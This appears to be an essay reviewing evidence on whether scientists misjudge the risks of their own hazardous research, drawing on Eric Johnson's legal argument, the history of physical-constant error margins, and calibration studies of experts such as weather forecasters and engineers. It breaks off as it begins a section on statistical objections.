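# Evidence on whether scientists misjudge the risks of their own research

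## The claim and how it can be tested

Scientists and engineers who do hazardous research usually judge its dangers themselves, since they know the work best. Critics in law, psychology and risk management argue that they tend to misjudge the dangers, mostly by underestimating them, and that someone with no stake in the work should check their judgement. The legal scholar Eric E. Johnson (2016) made this case at length in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*. He examined United States government agencies that alter deadly viruses, run experimental reactors and particle colliders, and launch plutonium into space, and concluded that courts should be able to review their decisions.

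One of his cases is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. The scientists knew the chain reaction might run out of control in the middle of the city. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge, approved the experiment anyway and chose not to tell the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, who was a lawyer. Compton later explained that Hutchins could only have said no, because he would have been thinking of the university's welfare, and that "this answer would have been wrong". The reactor ran without an accident, and Compton may well have had the physics right. But he also decided how much risk Chicago should bear, and nobody outside the project could examine his estimate or his decision.

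### Johnson's argument

Johnson gave four reasons to doubt that sound scientific method is enough to deal with any conflict of interest in assessing an experiment's danger. He was writing for readers who think it is enough, because they see assessing danger as just another part of science.

He began with moral hazard, taking more risk because others bear part of any loss. His example is the astronaut Mike Mullane, who stayed on the space shuttle's upper deck during re-entry to enjoy the view, although his job in an emergency was to open the escape hatch on the deck below. Mullane shared the added risk with his crewmates, who got nothing in return. The imbalance is much greater when research could cause a catastrophe, because a laboratory's staff get the results and the careers while everyone bears the danger.

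Congress gives an agency its purpose, but the staff also want the agency to survive because they have jobs and reputations to defend. Johnson cited the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 as a case where this mattered. The accident investigators partly blamed NASA's wish to avoid delays that opponents could have used against the shuttle programme. Mullane recalled that astronauts were terrified of saying anything that might lose them their place in line for a flight.

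Johnson's doubts about scientific neutrality rest mostly on the history of nuclear physics. In 1934, the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the uranium nucleus might split, and Fermi dismissed the idea. Robert Oppenheimer had theoretical reasons for thinking it could not split, and he held to them until a colleague showed him the signals on an oscilloscope. Johnson thinks these physicists tended to interpret nature in ways that would make nuclear physics safe. The episodes don't fully support that reading, because physicists who thought fission impossible were ruling out a source of energy as well as a danger, and the people who proved them wrong were also scientists. The episodes do show that eminent scientists can be confident but wrong about whether something dangerous is possible.

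Finally, Johnson argued that even honest and diligent people make predictable errors about risk. He named four biases:

- Myopia: people give immediate losses far more weight than later ones. The closure of a programme this year may count for more than cancers decades from now.
- Probability neglect: in Johnson's usage, people worry too much about sure losses and too little about unsure ones, even when the unsure loss is much larger.
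- Optimism: people trust, without evidence, that a costless way to avoid a future danger will turn up in time.
- Availability: people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and a disaster that has never happened offers no examples.

Most of the evidence for these biases comes from ordinary individuals, so Johnson needed to show that it also applies to groups and to experts, and the case for experts is harder to make. For groups, he cited a review by psychologists that found no clear-cut difference in how much such biases affect individual and group decisions. The economists Viscusi and Gayer argue similarly that government officials are human, so they are subject to the same anomalies as consumers, and also to political incentives.

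### Are experts exempt?

Johnson attributes to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein the view that training protects experts from these biases. Sunstein does prefer experts to the public. According to the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), a research group that studies disputes over risk, he would give as much risk regulation as possible to politically insulated agencies, whose members could be expected to reason deliberately instead of relying on rules of thumb. In support, Sunstein's *The Laws of Fear* (2001) describes a comparison the Environmental Protection Agency made in the late 1980s between the public's health concerns and those of its own experts. The public's top concerns included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, neither of which the experts thought deserved a high level of concern. Indoor radon ranked near the bottom of the public's list and high on the experts'.

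Sunstein's own wording is milder than the objection Johnson answers. He granted that experts "can have their own biases and agendas" and that public officials are as prone as anyone to judge by examples that come easily to mind. He claimed only that experts do better than the public. His experts were also ranking hazards that other people produce. An official who compares radon with waste dumps has little personal stake in the answer, while a physicist who assesses her own experiment may have her career at stake. Sunstein's claim could therefore hold for such officials even if Johnson is right about physicists who assess their own work.

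Another legal scholar, David Dana, answered the objection in 2003, and Johnson adopts his three replies. Dana argued that cognitive biases are part of how the brain works, so training cannot remove them. Experts do somewhat better than laypeople on some biases, but the differences are small, and he knew of no study in which experts did better on myopia. He added that biases have the most effect on very complex questions, the kind agency experts face. He also argued that experts are more prone than other people to overconfidence in their own judgements.

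These three replies are not equally strong. The lack of studies showing that experts are less myopic is a gap in the research, and it would exist even if nobody had looked. The point about complexity is plausible, but it compares easy questions with hard ones and doesn't show whether experts or laypeople do better on the hard ones. The point about overconfidence is the most useful because researchers can test it by asking experts how sure they are and counting how often they are right.

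Johnson's use of "probability neglect" also needs a correction. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, used the term to mean that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. For example, someone might pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900, and the same $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance, even though the average loss is 90 cents in the first case and less than one cent in the second. The usual result is too much fear. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, wrote that people who face a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of precautions. By that account, a physicist who dreaded destroying the world would be too cautious about a tiny chance of doing so.

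Sunstein also allowed for the opposite error. In his 2002 essay, he noted that people who neglect probability may also treat some risks as if they did not exist, and in *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) held that people sometimes fear things that pose little danger and sometimes neglect serious risks. Johnson's conclusion could therefore still be right, but probability neglect alone does not determine whether a scientist will overestimate or underestimate a risk. That depends largely on whether the danger frightens the scientist. Johnson suspects that people find doomsday scenarios too absurd to fear. This may be true of laboratory staff, but it remains a conjecture until someone measures it.

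### Four meanings of "misjudge"

A critic who says that a laboratory misjudged a risk may mean that its staff got the probability wrong, got the severity wrong, were too sure of their numbers, or accepted a danger others would have refused. The dispute over NASA's Cassini probe, which Johnson recounts, involved all four. Cassini carried 72 pounds of plutonium-238, and in August 1999 it swung past the Earth to gain speed on its way to Saturn. Protesters feared that a small navigation error would send it into the atmosphere, where it would burn up and scatter the plutonium.

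**Probability.** NASA put the chance of such an accident below one in a million. It put the chance for software errors at 3 in 1 trillion, and for navigation design errors at 7 in 10 billion. Weeks after Cassini passed safely, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, which came in too low and burned up because some of its software used English units instead of metric. The comparison is loose, since the orbiter had to go into orbit and Cassini only had to fly past, but the loss still makes it hard to put much trust in the estimate for software errors.

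**Severity.** NASA estimated that a burn-up would cause about 5,000 cancer deaths. The physicist Michio Kaku thought 200,000 was a fairer figure, the biologist John Gofman said up to 1 million, and the radiological physicist Ernest Sternglass suggested 40 million. If the chance of a burn-up is one in a million, the expected number of deaths (deaths multiplied by probability) is 0.005 using NASA's figure and 40 using Sternglass's.

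**Uncertainty.** Sternglass's figure is 8,000 times NASA's. Even if 5,000 was the best single estimate, anyone who gave it with a narrow margin of error would have claimed to know more than the science allowed.

**Acceptability.** Two people could agree on all these numbers, and neither be wrong about a fact, yet disagree about whether exploring Saturn was worth the risk. Johnson points out that "safe" is an adjective, not a number, so scientists who call an experiment safe have made a policy judgement as well as a calculation.

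Later events can show that an estimate of a probability, a death toll or an error margin was wrong, but not that someone was wrong to find a risk acceptable. If a study finds that scientists are more tolerant of some danger than the public, that alone does not show that the scientists are mistaken.

Moral hazard is a separate problem from these four. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, including its director. The director knows both numbers, is no surer of them than the evidence allows, and agrees with the public that the results don't justify one expected death. But the director's own chance of dying is only 1 in 1,000, and a great discovery may be worth that risk to the director. Going ahead would be selfish, but it would involve no error of judgement. Better forecasting would not help, though changing who decides or who pays for accidents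 might.

Johnson therefore gives two independent reasons for an outside check. Moral hazard would be a reason even if scientists estimated every risk perfectly, and bias would be one even if they were perfectly unselfish. The two overlap in motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence, often without realising it, so that it favours a conclusion one wants. In that case self-interest does produce a wrong estimate, which an investigator can look for.

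### Basic terms

Researchers who study errors of judgement use several terms that everyday speech lumps together as overconfidence. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and results | An engineer gives each of 100 parts a 90% chance of passing a test. If about 90 pass, she is well calibrated. If 70 pass, she was too confident. |
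| Overprecision | Too much certainty that one's estimate is right, which shows in error margins that are too narrow | A physicist gives ranges for 20 quantities and is 90% sure of each. About 18 ranges should contain the true value, and 10 do. |
| Overplacement | Rating oneself above others by more than the facts allow | Ten laboratories each claim to be among the two safest of the ten. At least eight are wrong. |
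| Optimism bias | Expecting one's own outcomes to be better than the evidence warrants | Each year 1 in 20 laboratories of some kind has a serious spill. A director whose safeguards are no better than average puts his own chance at 1 in 100. |

Evidence for one form of overconfidence is not evidence for another. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, showed that two of the best-known forms, overestimating one's score and overestimating one's rank, tend to occur under opposite conditions. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy suggest that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when guessing about others. For example, someone might expect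 everybody to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz that turns out to be very hard, so that she and most others score 2. She might then guess 3 for herself and 4 for the rest, which overestimates her score and underestimates her rank.

Overprecision is more persistent. Moore and Healy report that when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer to a numerical question, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain it less than half the time. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, report a figure as low as 50%.

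Moore and Healy also cite findings that count against Johnson's view. People overestimate many unlikely dangers, including the chance of being injured in a terrorist attack and the chance of dying within the next year. People were judging dangers to themselves, so the findings do not show how a virologist rates the risks of her own laboratory. They do rule out any general law that people dismiss small chances of disaster.

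### Which evidence counts most

The strongest evidence comes from comparing judgements that scientists recorded in advance with what then happened. Johnson gives one example. At the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, the chemist George Kistiakowsky expected a yield of about 1 kiloton and stood on an earthen mound five miles away to watch. The yield was 18.6 kilotons, so his estimate for his own experiment was too low by a factor of almost 19. One estimate proves little, but a hundred, collected without regard to how they turned out, would show whether the errors lean one way. Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to score forecasts of them. Researchers have to score forecasts of more common things instead, such as physical measurements, costs or minor accidents, and assume that scientists judge catastrophic risks in the same way.

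Experiments on experts are the next strongest evidence. The experimenter knows the right answers and can put the same questions to laypeople. But the questions are often artificial, and the expert has nothing to lose by answering wrongly and no project to protect. Experiments on students or the general public are weaker still, because they don't address the objection that scientists' training may prevent such errors.

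Differences between groups of experts are harder to interpret. Johnson, citing *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), reports that where experts disagree about risks, their views vary with political ideology, institutional affiliation and gender. If two groups put different probabilities on the same accident, at least one of them is wrong, and something besides the shared evidence is probably influencing their estimates. The difference alone does not show, for example, whether scientists who work for an industry underrate its dangers or those outside it overrate them.

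Case histories chosen after an accident are the weakest evidence. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each put their chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, and all of them are right. On average, one will have a disaster, and its reassuring estimate will look foolish to investigators even though it was correct. Collins observes in *Overconfidence* that people who tell stories of overconfidence before a failure have rarely assessed that confidence beforehand. Much of Johnson's material, including *Columbia* and the early dismissals of fission, is of this kind. Such cases can show how a mistake happened but not how often scientists make one, because nobody has counted the projects in which equally confident people turned out to be right.

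## Error margins that are too narrow

When physicists publish a measurement of something like the speed of light, they include a margin of error, which is a judgement about their own work. A better measurement years later may show whether the margin was wide enough. Journals contain many thousands of these judgements, so researchers can check those that turned out well as well as those that turned out badly.

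### How a scientist arrives at a margin

Suppose a chemist weighs a sample 100 times and gets slightly different readings. She can calculate one part of her error margin, the statistical error, from the scatter of the readings, usually measured by the standard deviation. When errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), about 68% of results fall within one standard deviation of the true value and about 95% within two. Averaging more readings reduces the statistical error, and the average of 100 has a tenth of the error of a single reading.

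Taking more readings doesn't correct a systematic error, such as a balance that reads too heavy every time. The chemist can measure some systematic errors by weighing a standard of known mass. She has to use her judgement for others, such as how far off a theoretical correction might be. The physicist David Bailey (2016) writes in *Not Normal* that one way of measuring the radius of the proton needs more than 20 theoretical corrections, each a possible source of error. To get the final margin, the chemist adds the squares of the separate errors and takes the square root, so a statistical error of 6 micrograms and a systematic error of 8 micrograms give a margin of 10 micrograms.

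This sum leaves out errors that nobody has thought of. Bailey's example is the Large Electron Positron collider, where physicists measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson. For the first five years, they did not know that current leaking from a local railway line was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnetic field, so they could not have estimated the effect.

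Scientists look for such problems by changing the conditions of an experiment and checking whether the result changes. If it does, they can correct the fault or widen the margin. But they will miss a fault that has the same effect under all the conditions they try, and they can mistake the effect of a small one for the expected scatter. The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, concluded that published margins always omit some systematic errors, which independent groups gradually discover by comparing results.

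Leaving these errors out isn't careless, since any figure for them would be a guess. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, argue that scientists must investigate what could be wrong with a measurement, but that the investigation need not produce a number. The omission becomes a problem when readers assume that the published margin covers every source of error.

### The history of the physical constants

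In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff tested error margins by comparing old measurements of physical constants with newer, more precise ones. The newer values also have errors, but small ones have little effect on the comparison. For example, if the new margin is a quarter of the old one, it adds only about 3% to the expected spread of the differences between the old and new values.

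Henrion and Fischhoff's main measure was the surprise index, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, define as the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 old standard deviations from the old result. For example, if an old result was 50 with a standard deviation of 2, a new result below 45.4 or above 54.6 would be a surprise. If the old margins were right and the errors normally distributed, about 2% of new results would be surprises. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that Henrion and Fischhoff found between about 10% and 40%, depending on the set of measurements.

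Margins can also be too narrow around recommended values, which specialists work out by combining the best measurements available. A single laboratory's margin may cover only the errors it knows about, but a recommended value's margin is supposed to account for all errors. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a review for the US Climate Change Science Program, redrew Henrion and Fischhoff's graph for the speed of light. It shows that for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the margin around the recommended value did not include the modern value.

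That is less damning than it sounds. A margin of one standard deviation should miss the true value about a third of the time, and successive recommendations probably drew on many of the same measurements, so the 25 years do not amount to many separate failures. But the speed of light is not the only case. The philosopher Fabien Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, plotted the recommended values of the Planck constant, a basic quantity of quantum physics, from 1941 onwards. The values converged and the margins shrank, but several times, including between 1950 and 1952, the value jumped so far that the old and new margins did not overlap.

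Henrion and Fischhoff describe two errors that show how this can happen. In 1912, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops move through air. Fifteen years later, his result turned out to be wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. The other error was in measurements of a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Before 1973, six teams got results that agreed reasonably well, and a reviewer could easily have taken this as proof that they were right. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

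Physicists knew about the problem long before 1986. In 1961, W. J. Youden wrote in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the stated error. He thought the calculated errors had little to do with the real ones.

Error margins have remained too narrow even as measurement techniques have improved. Shlyakhter followed successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime and found that the errors shrank over the years, but the margins shrank too, so the errors stayed just as large relative to the margins. The problem persists for the gravitational constant. Rothleitner and Schlamminger (2017), in *Measurements of the Newtonian constant of gravitation, G*, reviewed more than a dozen precise measurements from three decades and found about five times as much scatter as the stated margins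 imply.

### Bailey's 41,000 measurements

Bailey ran a much larger test, using about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics, and exercises in which many laboratories measure the same thing and compare results. He required at least five independent measurements of each quantity and kept results that were later withdrawn or corrected.

Bailey did not need to know the true values. He paired up the measurements of each quantity and divided the difference between the two results by their combined margin:

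z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and u₁ and u₂ are their margins of one standard deviation. If one team reports 80 with a margin of 3 and another reports 100 with a margin of 4, the results differ by 20 and the combined margin is √(9 + 16) = 5, so z is 4. If the margins were right and the errors were normally distributed, about 6 pairs in 100,000 would have a z above 4, but in nuclear physics about 5 in 100 did.

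The table gives the share of pairs that disagreed by more than one, two, three and five combined margins. Bailey weighted the pairs so that every measurement counted equally.

| Field | More than 1 | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
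| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Expected of a normal distribution | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

Physicists call a disagreement in the last column "five-sigma", after the Greek letter that stands for the standard deviation. If errors followed a normal distribution, about 6 pairs in 10 million would disagree this much. The observed rates are roughly 40,000 times higher in particle physics, 60,000 times higher in nuclear physics and 200,000 times higher between laboratories.

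The figures in the first column are much closer to what a bell curve predicts. In nuclear physics, 38% of pairs disagreed by more than one combined margin, compared with an expected 32%. Bailey concluded that researchers judge the general scale of their errors fairly well, and physicists may even overestimate it. But researchers misjudge large errors, which are far more common than a bell curve predicts. If errors followed a bell curve, disagreements of more than ten margins would practically never happen. In nuclear physics, 3.3% of pairs disagreed by more than five margins, and 0.9% still disagreed by more than ten.

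A scientist can therefore be realistic about the size of typical errors and still be much too sure that nothing has gone badly wrong. This matters for hazardous research, where the concern is usually a large error.

The rates of disagreement can overstate or understate how often error margins are too narrow. If one of ten measurements of a quantity is an outlier, it can cause disagreements in nine of the 45 pairs. Medical trials may also disagree because their patients differed, without anyone having made a mistake. On the other hand, comparing results doesn't reveal errors that the results share. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time agree better than results published far apart, which suggests that physicists' expectations or shared methods affect what they report.

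Old or sloppy work does not explain the large errors. About 93% of the comparisons between laboratories were less than 16 years old, yet these comparisons had the highest rate of large errors. In 1996, Germany's national measurement institute reported a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. It took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but wrong assumption about one part of the apparatus.

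Bailey also looked at six leading national laboratories. When they compared physical standards such as length and mass, large errors were much rarer, though still more common than expected from the bell curve. Large errors were common again when the same six laboratories did chemical analysis, such as measuring mercury in salmon, so general competence can't explain the difference. Bailey credits the better results for physical standards to shared methods and regular comparisons.

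### Experts asked for a range

When nobody can measure a quantity, analysts often ask experts for a range. In 1969, Alpert and Raiffa reported that when people gave ranges meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, only a third of the true values fell inside. The statistician Andrew Gelman recounts this in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) and calculates that, if errors are normally distributed, such ranges need to be about one and a half times as wide to contain half the true values. People do worse with ranges meant to contain 98% of true values. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that in typical studies, which cover experts as well as laypeople, 20% to 45% fell outside such ranges, rather than the intended 2%.

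In the 1970s, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven prominent geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soils and foundations, to predict the height at which a real embankment on clay would fail. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained the actual height.

If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors unrelated, all seven would have missed only about once in 128 such tests. But their errors were probably related, because they all judged the same clay and may have used similar methods, so the result is closer to one failed prediction than to seven. Still, a client who consulted all seven and found them equally confident would have learned little about how far to trust them.

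A much larger source is the collection of expert studies at Delft University of Technology. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes 45 panels, in which 521 experts made about 67,000 estimates. Nearly three quarters of the estimates concern nuclear applications, volcanoes and dams, so these experts were much closer to hazardous work than students answering a quiz. For each quantity, they usually gave a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that they thought there was a 90% chance that the true value lay between the low and the high.

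Most of the estimates concern things that nobody can check, such as how toxic a substance is to humans. Nearly all the panels therefore also answered calibration questions, whose answers the analysts knew or later learned, and the analysts scored and weighted the experts by their performance on these questions. If a well-calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for ten such questions, the chance that five or more of her ranges miss the true value is about 1 in 600, so even a short test can expose serious overprecision.

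The experts' performance varies a great deal. Cooke and Goossens write that the people who commission these studies often have to decide whether an expert who was confident but badly wrong should count as much as one who was accurate and precise. They also cite studies in which people's scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict their scores in their own field. This weakens any inference from quiz results, good or bad, to how well engineers make estimates in their own field.

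*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* asked both groups, during the pandemic, for ranges with a 75% chance of containing each of four outcomes by the end of the year. On average, the experts' ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes. Laypeople's forecasts were less accurate and their ranges contained fewer of the outcomes, even among those who scored highest on a numeracy test. This counts against David Dana's claim that experts are more prone to overconfidence than other people.

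Asking for ranges may also make people look more overconfident than they are. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author point out that people seem much more overconfident when they give ranges than when researchers ask about their confidence in other ways. They suggest that people asked for a range try to be informative as well as accurate, and so give a narrower one. For example, "between 1 and 500 metres" is almost certainly right about the height of an aircraft carrier, but it is too wide to be informative. This could explain some of the misses even if the experts held no false beliefs. The narrow ranges would still mislead a dam owner who needs an engineer's 90% range to be right 90% of the time.

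### What this means for hazard estimates

A scientist whose error margin is too narrow may have overestimated or underestimated the danger. Experts gave ranges that were too narrow for both COVID-19 and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The COVID-19 forecasters mostly expected fewer infections and deaths than there were, while the Ebola forecasters expected a worse outcome than the one that occurred.

Shlyakhter also found no consistent direction in the errors of a large set of US government forecasts. In 1983, 1985 and 1987, officials predicted how much energy various parts of the American economy would produce or consume in 1990. Many forecasts missed by far more than their ranges allowed, but about as many were too high as too low. This balance applies only to the forecasts Shlyakhter kept, since he left out about a quarter of them because their errors were so extreme. He also had to assume what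 probability the ranges represented, because the forecasters had not given one.

Hazard estimates are often more like forecasts than measurements, and the error margins on forecasts seem to be too narrow more often. Under a normal distribution, about 5% of true values should be more than two standard deviations from the estimate. Hammitt and Shlyakhter fitted a curve to past errors and estimated that the share is about a quarter for physical measurements and almost half for forecasts of population and energy use. Applying either figure to estimates of catastrophe would be a guess, because nobody can check those estimates against outcomes.

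Overprecision can still lead scientists to understate a danger when the probabilities are very low. Suppose a scientist is certain that the chance of an accident is 1 in a million, while a colleague thinks it is equally likely to be 1 in 100 million, 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. They have the same middle estimate, but the colleague's average is about 1 in 30,000, because the highest possibility outweighs the other two. If the accident would kill a million people, the scientist expects one death and the colleague expects about 34. The colleague may be wrong, and the true chance may be 1 in 100 million. But if the evidence justifies the colleague's uncertainty, the scientist has understated the expected harm, even though the scientist's middle estimate was not biased towards safety.

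Too much certainty can also make further study look pointless. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give an example that amounts to a project with a payoff of 1 minus an uncertain cost. The cost averages zero and can be negative, meaning a gain. If the cost is certain not to exceed 1, the project can't lose, and no study could change the decision. If the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 3, learning it in advance would be worth a third of the project's expected payoff. A manager who wrongly believed the cost couldn't exceed 1 would see no reason to pay for a safety study. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also construct a case in which overconfidence makes a study look too valuable, but they think that in risk analysis it usually makes studies look less valuable than they are.

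Grégis describes a dispute among the specialists who recommend values for physical constants over whether to prefer safe margins or precise ones. Some defended precise margins, arguing that errors would come to light and later work would correct them. That is reasonable for the Planck constant, where a mistake leads to a revised table, but it works less well for a laboratory that puts its yearly chance of a disastrous leak at 1 in a million. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the laboratory still has a 99.5% chance of running for 50 years without a leak, and without one its staff would have no reason to revise their estimate.

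## Feedback and well-calibrated experts

Some experts learn within minutes or days whether their predictions came true, and in a few of these groups, experts' confidence closely matches how often they are right. These groups are the best evidence against the view that experts are always overconfident. Whether this evidence applies to hazardous research depends on why they do so well and whether scientists who judge hazards work under similar conditions.

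### Bridge players and weather forecasters

A hand of bridge begins with an auction that sets the contract, which is the number of tricks one pair of players commits to winning. In a 1987 study by the psychologist Gideon Keren, players estimated, after the auction, the probability that the contract would succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

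In *Calibration and incentives*, Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) repeated the task with 190 amateurs at tournaments in Warsaw and collected 2,318 forecasts. About 75% of the contracts that players thought certain or nearly certain succeeded, as did about 40% of those they thought impossible or very unlikely, so the players were too sure of both success and failure. Wishful thinking doesn't seem to be the reason, because the player trying to fulfil the contract and the opponents trying to defeat it made similar forecasts. Paying for accuracy in two of the four tournaments made no difference, but the payments were small and went to only three players drawn at random.

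Amateurs and experts both see the result of every hand within minutes, so quick results alone are not enough for good calibration. Experts have usually played many more hands. They also have more reason to care about the odds, because the scoring rewards bidding a contract only if it is likely enough to succeed.

Weather forecasters have checked their confidence against results since at least 1906. That year W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, published the results of 1,951 forecasts he had graded by how sure he was of each. He was right in 98.5% of the forecasts he had called almost certain, 93.8% of those in his middle grade and 78.7% of those he had called doubtful. If anything, he was underconfident about the doubtful ones. Seventy years later, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined four years of rain forecasts from Chicago and found that it rained about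 as often as predicted across nearly the whole range of probabilities.

In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the research up to that time and concluded that weather forecasters were well calibrated but that people were overconfident in most other tasks. Some data suggested that forecasters also gave realistic ranges for quantities such as the next day's highest temperature, while almost everyone else's ranges were too narrow. The reviewers could not tell whether this was due to the forecasters' training, their experience, special instructions or the kind of quantity they were predicting.

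A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the wetter days from the drier ones. Murphy called this ability "resolution". A forecaster needs both calibration and resolution, and so does a scientist who has to say which of two experiments is more dangerous.

### How feedback corrects confidence

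Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 100 days, and it rains on 70 of them. If her forecasts were right, it should have rained on about 80, give or take four, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. After only ten such days, seven of them wet, she would have had no reason to suspect a problem. To detect an error like this, she needs many predictions that are similar enough to count together.

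Next, she looks through her record for the days she was wrong. She may find that she forecast winter fronts accurately but was too confident about summer storms. She lowers her figure for summer storms and checks it against the next hundred. Without a written record, she would have to remember how sure she had been, and people can easily believe afterwards that they had doubts all along.

A weather forecaster needs fast feedback because she keeps forecasting while she waits for results. If each result took ten years, she would make thousands of forecasts with the same fault before she discovered it. The feedback must also be clear. A forecast of rain can be checked against a rain gauge, but a forecast that "conditions will deteriorate" is so vague that she can count most of her misses as near hits.

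According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, extensive practice with clear, immediate feedback can reduce overestimation, overplacement and overprecision, but people rarely get such feedback, and some ignore it when they do. As a young man, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The training school's statistics showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt sure of his judgment of each new candidate.

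Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease, and each new case made him more confident. In a laboratory, a near miss can mislead staff who take the lack of harm as a sign that their precautions work.

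### Which professions judge well

By the early 1990s, psychologists had two bodies of research on experts, one mostly admiring and the other mostly critical. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that the two disagreed because they covered different kinds of work. The admiring research had looked mainly at fields such as physics, where the things that experts judge stay the same, while the critical research had looked mainly at fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge human behaviour.

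Shanteau found evidence of skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly.

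Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the two lists. Experts tend to do well when problems repeat, when they can break a problem into parts and analyse it objectively, and when they find out how their judgements turned out. They tend to do badly when each problem is unique and they get no feedback. He also associated good performance with work in which people expect some errors. Hazardous research fits this description poorly, because people try to prevent every serious error and so have few to learn from.

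Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had spent his studying people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions under pressure. They set out to find where they disagreed. In 2009, Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reported that they agreed on almost everything of substance. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

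- The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues. A building that is about to collapse in a fire probably gives some sign of it beforehand. The price of a share already reflects any public information that could predict it, so a trader has nothing to go on.
- The expert must have had the chance to learn the cues, through long practice with quick and unmistakable feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns have seen enough sick infants to recognise some infections before the blood tests do.

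Neither a predictable task nor a chance to learn from experience is enough alone. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Political experts had plenty of experience, but in a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, their long-term forecasts were no better than those of people who read newspapers. An experienced firefighter has mostly learned from ordinary fires, and may have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper burns when the heat shielding on its supports is damaged.

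Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, like the nurses, physicians and auditors who appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain and temperature better than they predict hail. This may explain why physicists are on Shanteau's good list but supply many of Eric Johnson's examples of bad judgement. A physicist can be very good at the daily work of physics without having had any practice at judging whether a new experiment could cause a disaster. Even in their daily work, physicists may wait years for a better measurement to test their error margins, which may be one reason those margins are so often too narrow.

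Kahneman had noticed that financiers and intelligence analysts get good feedback on their short-term judgements and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones. Klein had noticed that engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence and name a colleague who knows more. If hazard scientists are like Klein's engineers, Johnson's charge is too broad. But Kahneman and Klein agreed that how confident an expert feels is a poor guide to whether the expert is right, because sound and mistaken intuitions feel the same.

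Their conclusions concern intuitive judgements, whereas scientists usually calculate risks. But scientists still use intuition to decide which failures to include in the calculation and which assumptions are safe. Technical training does not always prevent mistakes in such judgements. In a 1971 study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, relied on intuition to recommend sample sizes for realistic experiments. They chose badly, although they knew the rules that would have given better answers.

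### The statistical objection

Another defence of experts, and of people in general, is that much of the overconfidence found in psychology studies comes from how researchers measure it. Most of this dispute is about general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, where people choose one and say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%.

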